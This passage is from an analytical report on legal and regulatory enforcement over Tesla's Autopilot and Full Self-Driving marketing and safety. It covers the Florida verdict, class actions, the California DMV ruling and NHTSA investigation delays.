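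The jury considered claims of defective design and inadequate warnings, not false advertising, although the victims' lawyers used Tesla's promotion of Autopilot to explain why McGee trusted it. The verdict is therefore the closest there has been to a test of the argument NHTSA has used since 2016, that carmakers must design for drivers who will foreseeably stop watching the road. McGee's conduct strongly favored Tesla's defense. He was looking for a phone on the floor, and Tesla said he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame but still held Tesla liable.

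Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. It said McGee deserved all the blame and that car makers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised nothing new.

The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July with trade groups that represent insurers and technology companies. They argue that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. On the same day, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory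 damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million.

Some accounts say Tesla settled this case, apparently confusing it with others. Before the trial, Tesla refused an offer from the victims' lawyers to settle for $60 million, according to a court filing reported by Fortune (2025). The Chamber's page lists the appeal as pending. Within weeks of the verdict, Tesla did settle two California lawsuits over fatal crashes, one brought by the family of a teenager and the other over the deaths of two people in December 2019, according to FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss*.

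No federal agency has obtained a result like the Florida verdict. NHTSA's Autopilot recall did not compensate anyone who was hurt. The punitive damages alone exceed the roughly $139 million that NHTSA can seek for a related series of violations. The verdict also gave Tesla a reason to settle other cases, which pays victims sooner. It is more doubtful that the award is large enough to change how Tesla designs or advertises its cars, since $243 million is about a day's sales at its 2024 revenue of nearly $98 billion.

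A jury awarding damages also cannot order Tesla to rename Autopilot, improve its driver monitoring or notify other owners, and a jury in the next case could reach the opposite conclusion. More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and Tesla had changed the software many times by then. California's DMV did far more than the verdict to change the names of Tesla's driver-assistance features, by threatening the company's licences.

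Settlements help the families but remove the chance of a public ruling. In another fatal Autopilot case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in May 2025 that the name itself was "plausibly misleading" and let the plaintiffs pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. "Plausibly" means only that the claim was strong enough to go forward. Chhabria also let them rely on Musk's statement that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver, though he dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed facts. Electrek reports that Tesla then settled on undisclosed terms. A trial would have let a jury decide whether the name had actually misled a driver, which is much closer to the FTC's question than anything the Florida jury had to answer.

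### Buyers who want their money back

Most Tesla owners have never crashed on Autopilot. Their complaint is that they paid for a capability the car did not have, and few people would sue a company of Tesla's size over several thousand dollars. A class action can decide many buyers' claims in one case if a judge certifies that the buyers have enough in common.

In California, Tesla owner Thomas LoSavio brought such a case under the state's consumer-protection laws, with added claims of fraud and negligence, according to the court's order in *In re: Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*. The case centred on Tesla's statement that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin certified classes, but only for buyers not bound by arbitration clauses, which appear in many sales contracts and send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court.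 She reasoned that thousands of buyers had probably seen the hardware statement. A law blog's summary of her order, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), explains that Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising and reaches customers directly through its website, newsletters, sales events and Musk's personal Twitter account. Buyers who have to order through Tesla's site are likely to have read what it says there.

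The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the class certification on 16 October 2026. The three judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every class member had been exposed to the statement, and that what each buyer had seen raised too many individual questions. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the ruling did not decide whether Tesla's advertising was false. LoSavio's own case continues. The drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

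Two hypothetical buyers illustrate the judges' concern. One reads the hardware statement on Tesla's site in 2019 and pays for FSD because of it. The other buys the same car on a phone after a friend's test drive and never sees the statement. If both are in the class, Tesla would have to compensate someone it never misled with that statement. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the court had underestimated how central the statement was to Tesla's marketing. They have a point, since Tesla had few other ways of reaching customers.

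The FTC would not face this problem, because it does not have to prove which consumers read a claim. The class failed because it involved thousands of separate purchases with slightly different histories, and Congress gave an agency power to stop deceptive claims on everyone's behalf for that same reason. If the October ruling stands, buyers will mostly have to sue one by one to have a court decide whether the hardware claim was deceptive. A case on behalf of all buyers would then have to come from the FTC or state officials, who so far have brought only California's case.

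### Fraud investigations

Investors have done no better than car buyers. They lost an appeal against Tesla in December 2025 partly because they had not identified any false statement they could sue over, as Perera (2025) reported in *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*. They also had not made an adequate case that Tesla meant to deceive, and the judges refused in January 2026 to rehear the suit, according to *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026). Securities law requires intent to deceive, or at least serious recklessness, but the FTC's test requires neither, so the investors' loss is weak evidence of how an FTC case would go.

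Criminal prosecutors have also looked into Tesla. Hawkins (2022), in *Tesla's self-driving claims are reportedly under criminal investigation*, wrote that the Justice Department was investigating at least a dozen crashes involving Autopilot. In May 2024 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that the department was examining possible wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications) and that the SEC was examining whether Tesla had deceived investors. Prosecutors were still gathering information at that point, according to Gilboy (2024), in *Tesla Faces Fraud Investigation From DOJ, SEC Over 'Full Self-Driving' Claims*. Tesla has confirmed in its filings that the Justice Department sent subpoenas about Autopilot and FSD, and has said that no agency had concluded there was any wrongdoing. Neither the department nor the SEC appears to have brought a case since.

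A criminal conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt that someone at Tesla intended to defraud customers. Musk has predicted full autonomy for about a decade and has been wrong every time, but a jury could take that for optimism. The hardware claim may be easier to prosecute, because it was a statement about equipment already in the car. That case would depend on when Tesla's engineers concluded that Hardware 3 could not support full autonomy, and whether the company kept selling the self-driving option after they had said so.

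## How did California win a ruling against Tesla, and why did it take more than four years?

California's DMV charged Tesla with false advertising and won. The FTC has never publicly brought such a charge against the company. The DMV had the advantage of licensing Tesla's factory and showrooms, and it did not have to find a customer whom Tesla had deceived. But it opened its inquiry in May 2021 and did not issue a decision until 16 December 2025.

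### The charges

The consumer groups that wrote to the FTC in May 2018 also wrote to the DMV. Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018) argued that Tesla's cars did not meet California's legal definition of autonomous, and that Tesla's claims about Autopilot therefore broke the state's Vehicle Code. In July 2019 they sent a second letter to Steve Gordon, the department's incoming director, who was still in charge when the DMV ruled against Tesla more than six years later.

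Meanwhile, the DMV was studying Tesla's software for another reason. Companies need a state permit to run autonomous vehicles, and officials wanted to know whether cars using the test version of FSD counted as autonomous. According to *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*, a copy of a Verge article, the department took part in several demonstrations, including one in November 2020, consulted experts at UC Berkeley and concluded that FSD was a Level 2 system. Tesla therefore did not need the permit, but the DMV now had its own finding that a product called Full Self-Driving could not drive itself, which was awkward for Tesla's marketing.

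The California DMV served its original accusation, or formal charges, against Tesla on 28 July 2022 and filed an amended one in November 2023. News reports date the charges to 2022, while the DMV's press releases date them to 2023. The department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) mentions only the later filing, which makes the case look about 16 months shorter than it was.

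California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), which concerns Tesla's dealer licence, sets out the charge in three pages. It lists the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and two passages from Tesla's website. In one, Tesla wrote that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In the other, it described a car that would check its owner's calendar to work out where to go, drop the owner at the entrance and park itself.

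The DMV cited a Vehicle Code ban on untrue or misleading advertising, a regulation against advertising claims that have no basis in fact, and a consumer-protection statute. It also anticipated Tesla's main defence, arguing that the website's small print about active supervision did not cure the violation because it contradicted the product names, and that this contradiction was itself misleading.

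None of these rules was written for driver assistance, but in 2022 the legislature passed one that was. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* summarises it as a ban on car makers misleading consumers about how autonomous their vehicles are. The July 2022 accusation does not cite this law and lists only statements made that month or earlier. The DMV charged Tesla under general advertising rules, much as the consumer groups had proposed in 2018, so the lack of a specific law doesn't explain the delay. The new law should make a later case simpler because it is aimed at exactly this kind of claim.

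### Tesla's defence and the judge's answers

The DMV had to bring its case before an administrative law judge, who hears the evidence and proposes a decision that the department can adopt or change. The judge, Juliet Cox, works for a separate state body, the Office of Administrative Hearings.

Tesla first tried to have the case dismissed, pointing to its disclosures and saying that some of its statements concerned what the cars would do in future, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Cox refused on 10 June 2024. Stempel's *Tesla must face California's false-marketing claims concerning Autopilot* reports that she held that the accusations would, if true, support action against Tesla, but did not decide whether they were true.

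She heard the evidence from 21 to 25 July 2025. By then Tesla was also arguing that the proceeding violated its Seventh Amendment right to a jury (Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025)). The US Supreme Court has never applied that amendment to the states, so Tesla may have raised the point mainly to preserve it for appeal to a higher court.

The DMV's evidence included surveys of what people thought a Tesla could do after seeing the company's marketing. Cox also considered a video of a Tesla apparently driving itself, which the company had left on its website for nearly four years (ABC30's *Tesla faces 30-day car sale ban for misleading use of 'Autopilot' branding*).

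In her proposed decision of 20 November 2025, Cox found both names misleading, for different reasons. She considered "Full Self-Driving Capability" simply false. Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. In a passage that Daily Dot quotes, Cox wrote that a reasonable consumer probably would believe such a car could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention". Tesla said its sentence about trips with no action from the driver described future intent, but Cox pointed out that it was in the present tense.

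The case against "Autopilot" was less clear-cut. Tesla has long said that the word refers to aircraft autopilots, which still need a pilot. Cox accepted that the name was not unambiguously false, but found that a reasonable person could take it to mean that the driver need not pay constant attention. She placed Tesla's use of it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberately ambiguous advertising.

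Tesla's lawyer said at the hearing that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained the need for supervision (Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025)). Cox still ruled against both names, so she evidently did not think the explanations were enough to correct the impression they gave.

After the ruling, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward." Cox had already written that the DMV's power over advertising "does not depend on evidence that any particular advertising actually has deceived" anyone. *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*, a copy of a TechCrunch story, also quotes her as saying that the department may act to prevent deception. The DMV could therefore win with evidence that would not have helped the buyers in the federal class action, who each had to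 show that they had seen Tesla's hardware claim.

Having no customers in its case hurt the DMV's request for restitution. Its accusation had sought restitution "according to proof" for people who had lost money. Cox refused because the case had not established any loss she could quantify, and because calculating one would have been impractical. Buyers had paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for Full Self-Driving, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the ruling returned none of it.

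### Was the penalty lenient?

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. She wrote that the DMV had no reason to expect Tesla to change the Autopilot name unless the company faced suspension. The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, which means it will never take effect.

The dealer suspension was conditional, and news reports gave Tesla's deadline as either 60 or 90 days. The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now* explains that the DMV put the suspension on hold for 90 days. Within the first 60, Tesla could file a statement that it had stopped using "Autopilot" for features below Level 3 or had improved them to Level 3. The DMV would then have 15 days to reply, and if it was satisfied, the suspension would never take effect.

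The order did not require Tesla to do anything about FSD, because the company had replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV amended its accusation. Tesla had to give up "Autopilot", which Cox found ambiguous, but kept most of the "Full Self-Driving Capability" name, which she found false.

In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that the company had complied and would keep both licences. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) doubted that Tesla's compliance would change what consumers believe. The doubt has some basis, since NHTSA was still questioning Tesla about the website slogan "Drives for You"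 that July.

The DMV could be accused of going easy on a large employer, and the best evidence is what its director, Gordon, told reporters. *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales* (Mui and Nieves, 2025) quotes him as saying of Tesla, "They're very important to the state." He said he wanted to be fair to the company and give it "one more chance". Tesla, whose factory and stores in the state employ more than 33,000 people, had warned of damage to California's economy.

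The DMV was tougher on Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi business, pulling its licence in 2023 after one of its cars ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. But the cases differ in more than company size. Cruise's cars drove themselves, and the DMV was responding to a serious injury that had just happened, whereas Tesla's case concerned the wording on a website.

The other reading is that the DMV got what it wanted because Tesla believed the threat to suspend its sales. *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics, reported that Tesla registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, or about 15,000 a month. At an assumed $40,000 each, a month's sales would be worth $600 million, although many buyers would have waited. Tesla kept the Autopilot name for nearly three and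 a half years after the DMV first accused it, then dropped the product within weeks of getting a deadline.

The threat may not have been Tesla's only reason. Complying also brought in revenue, because without Autosteer, buyers of new cars who wanted automatic steering had to subscribe to FSD. Still, the timing is hard to explain without the order, and the second reading fits the December decision better. Dropping the manufacturing suspension was also defensible, because the Fremont factory builds every Model 3 sold in North America, and closing it would have hurt workers and out-of-state buyers over advertising rules that apply in California. If the DMV was lenient, the stronger evidence is how long it let Tesla keep using the names before setting a deadline.

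### Where the time went

| Stage | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| First consumer-group letter to start of inquiry, May 2018 to May 2021 | 3 years |
| Inquiry to original accusation, July 2022 | 14 months |
| Original to amended accusation, November 2023 | 16 months |
| Amended accusation to refusal to dismiss, June 2024 | 7 months |
| Refusal to dismiss to hearing, July 2025 | 13 months |
| Hearing to proposed decision, November 2025 | 4 months |
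| Proposed decision to DMV decision, December 2025 | 1 month |

The case took about 55 months from the start of the inquiry, and 30 of those passed before the DMV filed its amended charges. Very little in the public record explains those 30 months. The original accusation lists five dates on which Tesla made the statements, one in May 2021 and four between 3 June and 12 July 2022. The evidence was mostly Tesla's own website, which anyone could have copied in a few hours.

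The department then spent a year researching the case before it asked for a hearing date, the Los Angeles Times reported. The research doesn't seem to have changed the central charge. The passage of the amended version that Bloomberg quoted repeats, in the same words, the DMV's 2022 allegation that Tesla's cars were not autonomous when the advertisements ran and still were not. The DMV has not explained the delay. It may have been gathering survey evidence or preparing for Tesla's lawyers, and it may have had too few lawyers. Without an explanation, these months are best described as time lost to the department's own choices, possibly under constraints that outsiders can't see.

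Procedure took up most of the other 25 months. Tesla was entitled to seek dismissal and to have a hearing, and Cox needed time to write her decision. The 13 months between her refusal to dismiss the case and the hearing are the hardest to attribute, because either side or a crowded calendar could have caused the delay.

The DMV also chose to wait three years before opening its inquiry. If it had filed its final charges six months after the 2018 letter, the same 25 months of procedure would have led to a ruling around the end of 2020, five years earlier than the actual one.

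### Tesla's lawsuit

Tesla's complaint against the DMV is dated 13 February 2026, four days before the department announced that the company had complied. Tesla filed it in the Los Angeles County Superior Court as case number 26STCP00629 (heise, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). It asked the court to vacate an order that it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

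Tesla obeyed the ruling and then sued over it. The two steps are compatible, though Electrek thought otherwise, because Tesla needed its dealer licence while it argued and companies have only a limited time to challenge an agency's decision in court. Electrek's explanation of the motive is more convincing. Tesla is staking its future on robotaxis, and an official finding that it misled people about self-driving could hurt it with investors and in lawsuits by crash victims.

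Tesla wants to be able to use the names again and objects that the DMV called no consumer witnesses and relied on a single law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). That objection will fail if the court shares Cox's view that the DMV does not have to show actual deception.

The free-speech argument may be stronger for "Autopilot" than for "Full Self-Driving". The Constitution does not protect false or inherently misleading advertising, but courts have been less willing to let states ban commercial speech that is only potentially misleading, particularly when a disclaimer could fix it. Cox found "Autopilot" ambiguous, and it is the name the DMV ordered Tesla to stop using. The DMV can answer that people misunderstood the name despite years of disclaimers, and Tesla's own poll for the hearing partly confirmed that they did.

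No ruling in the suit appears to have been reported by early December 2026. If Tesla wins, it could bring the Autopilot name back in California. The DMV would probably then turn to the 2022 naming law, and Tesla could raise the same free-speech objection to that law.

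## Is enforcement slower here than in ordinary defect cases, and do staff and law explain it?

NHTSA's driver-assistance investigations take far longer than its targets allow, as do nearly all its defect investigations, including those into rusty fuel tanks and failing seat belts. Most of the driver-assistance cases took about as long as ordinary ones, though two Tesla cases took much longer. Thin staffing accounts for some of the delay, but the agency was slow even while its defects office was growing. The law makes these cases harder than most, because the manufacturer can always argue that the driver should have been watching the road.

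### How long an ordinary case takes

The best baseline for ordinary defect cases is the inspector general's May 2023 audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*. It covers a random sample of 27 of the 69 investigations that the Office of Defects Investigation opened in 2018 and 2019, and eight hand-picked from the 31 it opened in 2021. It leaves out 2020 because the office changed its procedures that year. The cases concerned parts such as frame welds on Jeeps, steering on Honda Accords and circuit breakers on trolley buses. The audit describes none of them as a driver-assistance case, so they give a fair picture of the office's ordinary work.

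Twenty-six of the 27 earlier cases missed the office's time targets, as did seven of the eight later ones. Preliminary evaluations in the earlier sample had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days, against a target of 365. The six preliminary evaluations from 2021 averaged 296 days.

The drop in the average from 617 to 296 may not reflect real progress. Eleven of the earlier cases and four of the 2021 cases were still open when the auditors measured them, so the averages are too low, and the 2021 cases had had less time to run. The auditors also chose 2021 cases that began early in the year, which makes that sample less representative.

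NHTSA replied that a long investigation does not have to mean a slow remedy. Its deputy administrator, Sophie Shulman, wrote that the agency presses for fixes long before a case ends and may keep the case open after a recall to oversee the manufacturer. That is partly right, since the Autopilot case stayed open for four months after Tesla filed its recall. NHTSA also said it had revised its targets but did not give the new ones. However, the auditors found that informal pressure can fail. In one instance the office decided not to investigate because it understood that the manufacturer would soon act. Four months later the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember the conversation.

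The delays are older than Autopilot. The inspector general had already audited the office in 2002, 2004 and 2011. The 2011 audit recommended a process for justifying any investigation that overran. The office set one up, and the auditors closed the recommendation in March 2012, according to the then inspector general's Senate testimony, *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects* (Scovel, 2014). Another audit followed General Motors' recalls over faulty ignition switches. *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (Automotive Fleet, 2015) reported that the auditors blamed poor data analysis, the size and training of the staff, and the way NHTSA used its authority over car makers. The late cases in the 2023 audit came after all of this advice.

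### The driver-assistance cases against that baseline

The table compares the auditors' figures with four driver-assistance investigations. Counts marked "so far" run to 5 December 2026 and assume the case is still open, because NHTSA has announced no outcome.

| Case | First stage, in days (target 120) | Second stage, in days (target 365) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 2018–2019 sample | 617 | 1,001 |
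| Average of six cases, 2021 sample | 296 | not applicable |
| Honda Accord steering, 2021 | skipped | 307 |
| Autopilot and emergency vehicles, 2021 | about 300 | about 690 |
| Ford BlueCruise, 2024 | about 270 | over 420 by March 2026, still open |
| FSD in poor visibility, 2024 | 517 | 262 so far |
| FSD and traffic violations, 2025 | 424 so far | not reached |

In the random sample from 2021, 26 of 27 cases missed their targets, and the exception was the Honda case, which began with an owner's petition. All four driver-assistance cases also missed theirs, but this is weak evidence that such cases are slower, because there would be about an 86 per cent chance of all four running late even if they were no different from the sample. Their first stages were all shorter than the 2018–2019 average. Autopilot's second stage was also shorter than average, although it overran its target by more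 than ten months.

Two other Tesla cases look slower. NHTSA's check on whether the Autopilot recall worked has been open for 954 days, nearly twice the 488 days that similar checks averaged in the earlier sample. The investigation of unexpected braking lasted about 1,600 days, apparently without reaching a second stage. But ordinary cases can also be slow. An investigator told the auditors that one from April 2018 was still open after more than three years because the office and the manufacturer were discussing how to resolve it.

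Six cases are too few to settle much about whether enforcement is slower, especially when five involve one company. They also differ greatly in size, and the averages for ordinary cases come from earlier years and don't show how widely those cases vary. A gap of a few months between two cases could have many causes. NHTSA's public database would allow a better comparison. It lists 4,194 investigations with their opening dates and latest activity dates, so a researcher could compare driver-assistance cases with the other investigations the office opened in the same years.

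Even an ordinary pace may be too slow for cases like these. The Autopilot file included at least 13 fatal crashes. The office's scoring system is meant to put the worst defects first, but in September 2021 staff had not given a priority score to 41 per cent of the 182 issues under review. The auditors then followed ten of the highest-ranked issues, and more than eight months later the office was still reviewing five of them without having opened an investigation.

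Driver assistance may get quicker attention at this early stage. Staff told the auditors that an issue could count as "high interest" if it drew press coverage or concerned driver assistance. For example, NHTSA opened the poor-visibility case within months of Tesla's first report of the fatal crash. Most of the time in these cases has passed after NHTSA opened an investigation.

### Workload, approvals and goodwill

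Office staff told the auditors that the delays came from limited resources, a surge of letters from the public, slow approvals by management, and the time managers needed to word refusals of petitions tactfully. They also blamed the back-and-forth with manufacturers, including requests for more time, and the practice of "prioritizing cooperative working relationships with manufacturers".

Hiring more investigators would not fix all of these delays. In April 2021 a manufacturer asked for more time to answer questions due that June, and the office's leaders agreed the same month. Nobody told the investigator, so he or she did not draft the memo recording the extension until October, four months after the original deadline. The late memo may not have delayed the case, but a case that needs many approvals could lose a lot of time to lapses like this.

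NHTSA prefers cooperation because a manufacturer that volunteers a recall can save it years of hearings and litigation. But this gives the manufacturer considerable control over the pace. In one case the auditors examined, the office gave a company time to repair more cars under a service bulletin, which is an instruction to dealers, instead of moving towards an investigation. The office eventually opened one anyway, and the auditors concluded that the informal approach had delayed the recall. They recommended a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, but NHTSA wanted to keep its flexibility. This was the only one of their 12 recommendations that it rejected outright.

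The numbers also count against a pure staffing explanation. The office's staff grew 63 per cent between 2016 and 2021, from 54 to 88. Yet it opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations a year from 2015 to 2017 and 17 a year from 2018 to 2021, while engineering analyses fell from five a year to four. If a lack of people had been the main constraint, the office should have opened more cases or finished them much faster.

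The comparison is imperfect because the 88 people include those who manage recalls and analyse trends, so the number of investigators may have grown by less. New staff need training, and one investigator said that a new database had at first doubled the workload. The office also gets many recalls without a formal case, and the number of investigations would not include that work. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls. But the agency was slow to work out how many people it needed. The inspector general asked it in 2011 to assess the office's workforce, and Scovel told the Senate in April 2014 that it still had not finished.

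Congress has also been reluctant to increase funding for the defects office. In 2015 the Obama administration asked it to triple the office's budget, and a House subcommittee responded with an increase of $6.5 million for all of NHTSA, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA's Requested Budget Boost in Doubt* (2015). In its 2023 budget NHTSA requested 26 more positions for the office.

### The cuts of 2025

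In February 2025 NHTSA dismissed about 4 per cent of its roughly 800 employees as part of a government-wide cut to probationary staff, according to Shepardson (2025), in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*. The cuts included several people who worked on the safety of vehicle automation, according to *As Recalls Slow & Rulemaking Stalls*, a commentary by the law firm Reinhart. The agency called the losses "modest". It said it had kept the positions critical to its mission and was still considerably larger than four years earlier, according to Condon (2025), in *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency*.

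Far more people then took financial incentives to leave. Shepardson reported in July, citing data given to Congress, that NHTSA would shrink from 772 employees at the end of May to 555. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical staff.

The agency did shrink to about that size. It had 554 active employees in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026), and 545 in May, according to USAFacts, which compiles government statistics. The May figure is 7.9 per cent below the number in 2012. NHTSA had said it grew by 30 per cent under President Biden to about 800, which implies that it started with roughly 615. It is therefore smaller now than before that expansion, and its reassurance of February 2025 no longer holds.

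It is less clear how many defect investigators left. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows the vehicle safety account, which includes defect work, paid for the equivalent of 484 full-time staff in 2025 and 390 in 2026, a fall of nearly a fifth. The 2027 request is 368, but that further drop comes from moving 30 posts into a central department fund. The account also pays for research and rule-writing, so the defects office could have lost more or less than a fifth. Transportation Today's *Congress members warn 'gutting' NHTSA puts Americans at risk* reports Senator Maria Cantwell's claim that the agency's automation office had only four people at one point.

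New NHTSA investigations fell in early 2025 but then recovered, and much of the recovery took place even as hundreds of employees were leaving. By Reinhart's count, the agency opened four investigations between the change of administration and the end of March 2025, compared with 19 in the same quarter a year earlier. Sidley's *Open for Business* (2025) counted 28 new investigations from mid-March to the end of November, compared with 21 in the same months of 2024.

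The figures for 2026 are more worrying. NHTSA numbers its cases by type and year, and it opened preliminary evaluation number nine on 13 November. If the numbers run in sequence, it opened nine in ten and a half months, about half the 17 that Sidley counted in eight and a half months of 2025. On the same day it opened its seventh engineering analysis of the year, compared with an average of four a year before the cuts. A smaller office may be finishing old cases at the expense of new ones. But manufacturers may have recalled more cars before NHTSA opened a case, and a single year is a short record.

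The staff cuts cannot explain delays before 2025. The main Autopilot investigation opened and closed while NHTSA was growing towards its 2024 peak of 790 employees, and the first stage of the Ford investigation ended in January 2025. The cuts may have contributed to the delay in the FSD poor-visibility case, whose 120-day target fell on 14 February 2025, in the month of the first dismissals. The next 397 days passed while the agency was shrinking. But Tesla's difficulty in identifying FSD crashes in its own data probably slowed the case as well, and the public record doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

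Staff who remain may also have become more cautious. In 2025 the Transportation Department proposed a rule that would let companies accuse investigators of "personal animus" and ask the department's general counsel to step in, according to a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website that criticises the administration. An investigator who expects such an accusation might well gather more evidence before pressing a company. However, the document describes this as a concern about enforcement and cites no case that slowed down.

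### Proving a defect when the driver should have been watching

One of the ordinary cases in the 2023 audit concerned Ram pickup trucks whose steering linkage could come apart, leaving the driver unable to steer. To get a recall in such a case, NHTSA needs to show that the part fails in more than a trivial number of trucks. Hardly anyone would dispute that losing the steering is dangerous, and even an attentive driver could not prevent it.

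In a driver-assistance case, a driver who has agreed to watch the road may be able to prevent a crash when the system fails. NHTSA has to show that the system did something wrong or gave a poor warning, that the manufacturer could have foreseen drivers failing to step in and did too little about it, and that the resulting risk is unreasonable. Tesla can dispute each point and defeat the case by winning on any one.

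In the poor-visibility case, NHTSA's file has nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, or about one for every 356,000. Honda owners, by comparison, have sent 701 complaints about engines that fail to restart at a stop, the subject of an engineering analysis NHTSA opened in November 2026. The 1977 carburettor ruling suggests that so few crashes can be enough to establish a safety defect when the hazard is grave, but nobody could argue in the carburettor case that an alert driver would have prevented the engine fires.

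The government has lost a case because of a similar difficulty. In the 1980s it tried to make General Motors recall about 1.1 million cars from the 1980 model year, saying their rear wheels locked too early under braking. A federal judge ruled for the company in 1987, and an appeals court agreed the next year. Any car can skid, and the government had not proved that these cars were worse than others. Tesla could make the same kind of argument, since drivers without FSD also crash in fog.

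NHTSA could make its case in two ways. It could show that cars on FSD crash more often per mile in poor visibility than similar cars driven by people, but that requires Tesla's mileage data, broken down by driving mode and ideally by weather. Or it could show that a particular function, such as FSD's poor-visibility warning, does not work. A failed warning is much closer to a broken part than anything in the Autopilot investigation, where the system mostly worked as Tesla had designed it. This suggests the poor-visibility case should be easier, yet its first stage took over 200 days longer than Autopilot's, so legal difficulty is not the whole explanation.

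Two cases from the autumn of 2025 give a better idea of how much the driver matters. NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD and traffic violations on 7 October. Its next preliminary evaluation, by number, concerned Waymo's driverless cars, which were passing stopped school buses. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, at most about two months after that evaluation opened, while the Tesla case is still in its first stage after 14 months. Both cases involved software that broke traffic laws, and the same agency handled both with reduced staff, but Waymo had no driver to blame. Waymo's fault was also a single behaviour on a fairly small fleet, whereas FSD's alleged violations range from running red lights to wrong-way driving, and a company that needs permission to run taxis may be more willing to concede. Still, the comparison supports the view that a supervising driver makes a case slower to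 resolve.

### Evidence in the company's hands, and software that changes

Outsiders can sometimes find the fault behind a mechanical defect. In February 2007, a state trooper investigating a crash in a General Motors car used one of the company's service bulletins to work out that the airbag had not fired because the ignition switch had slipped out of position. According to Automotive Fleet, a congressional committee later found that his report "went unnoticed by GM and NHTSA for years", and the company did not recall the cars until 2014. So even ordinary defects can go uncorrected for seven years, about as long as the time between the first Autopilot death that NHTSA investigated and the Autopilot recall.

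A trooper at the scene of an FSD crash has much less evidence. Investigators may need to know whether the software detected a truck, what it planned to do and when it alerted the driver, and Tesla holds the records that show this. NHTSA can demand them, but it depends on the company to search properly and answer on time.

Car makers do not always comply. Toyota admitted that it had misled NHTSA about accelerators that stuck or caught on floor mats, and in 2014 it forfeited $1.2 billion. According to Scovel, investigators in that criminal case went through about 400,000 documents and interviewed more than 100 people. Establishing what a company knew can take that much work even when the fault is in a physical part such as a pedal. No agency has found that Tesla hid evidence of a defect, although NHTSA is auditing its late crash reports.

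Software is also harder to investigate than a cracked steering part because it can change during the investigation. A Tesla that crashed on one version of FSD may be running another by the time NHTSA's letter arrives, so investigators have to find out which version each car had, what each update changed, and whether crashes before and after an update involve the same fault. NHTSA still lacked some of this information when it upgraded the poor-visibility case.

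The manufacturer may also say that it has already fixed the problem, and testing that claim takes time. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 17 November 2025, three weeks before it filed the school-bus recall. The recall came quickly, but the remedy apparently did not work well. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in that investigation happened after the update, and the agency opened a new case on 6 November 2026, almost a year after the update, to find out why.

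Software can also make enforcement faster. A company can update two million cars in weeks without dealer visits, and because every car on a given version runs the same code, a fault that engineers reproduce on a test track probably exists in all of them. NHTSA needs engineers who can run such tests quickly to benefit from this, so the staff losses could hurt most among them.

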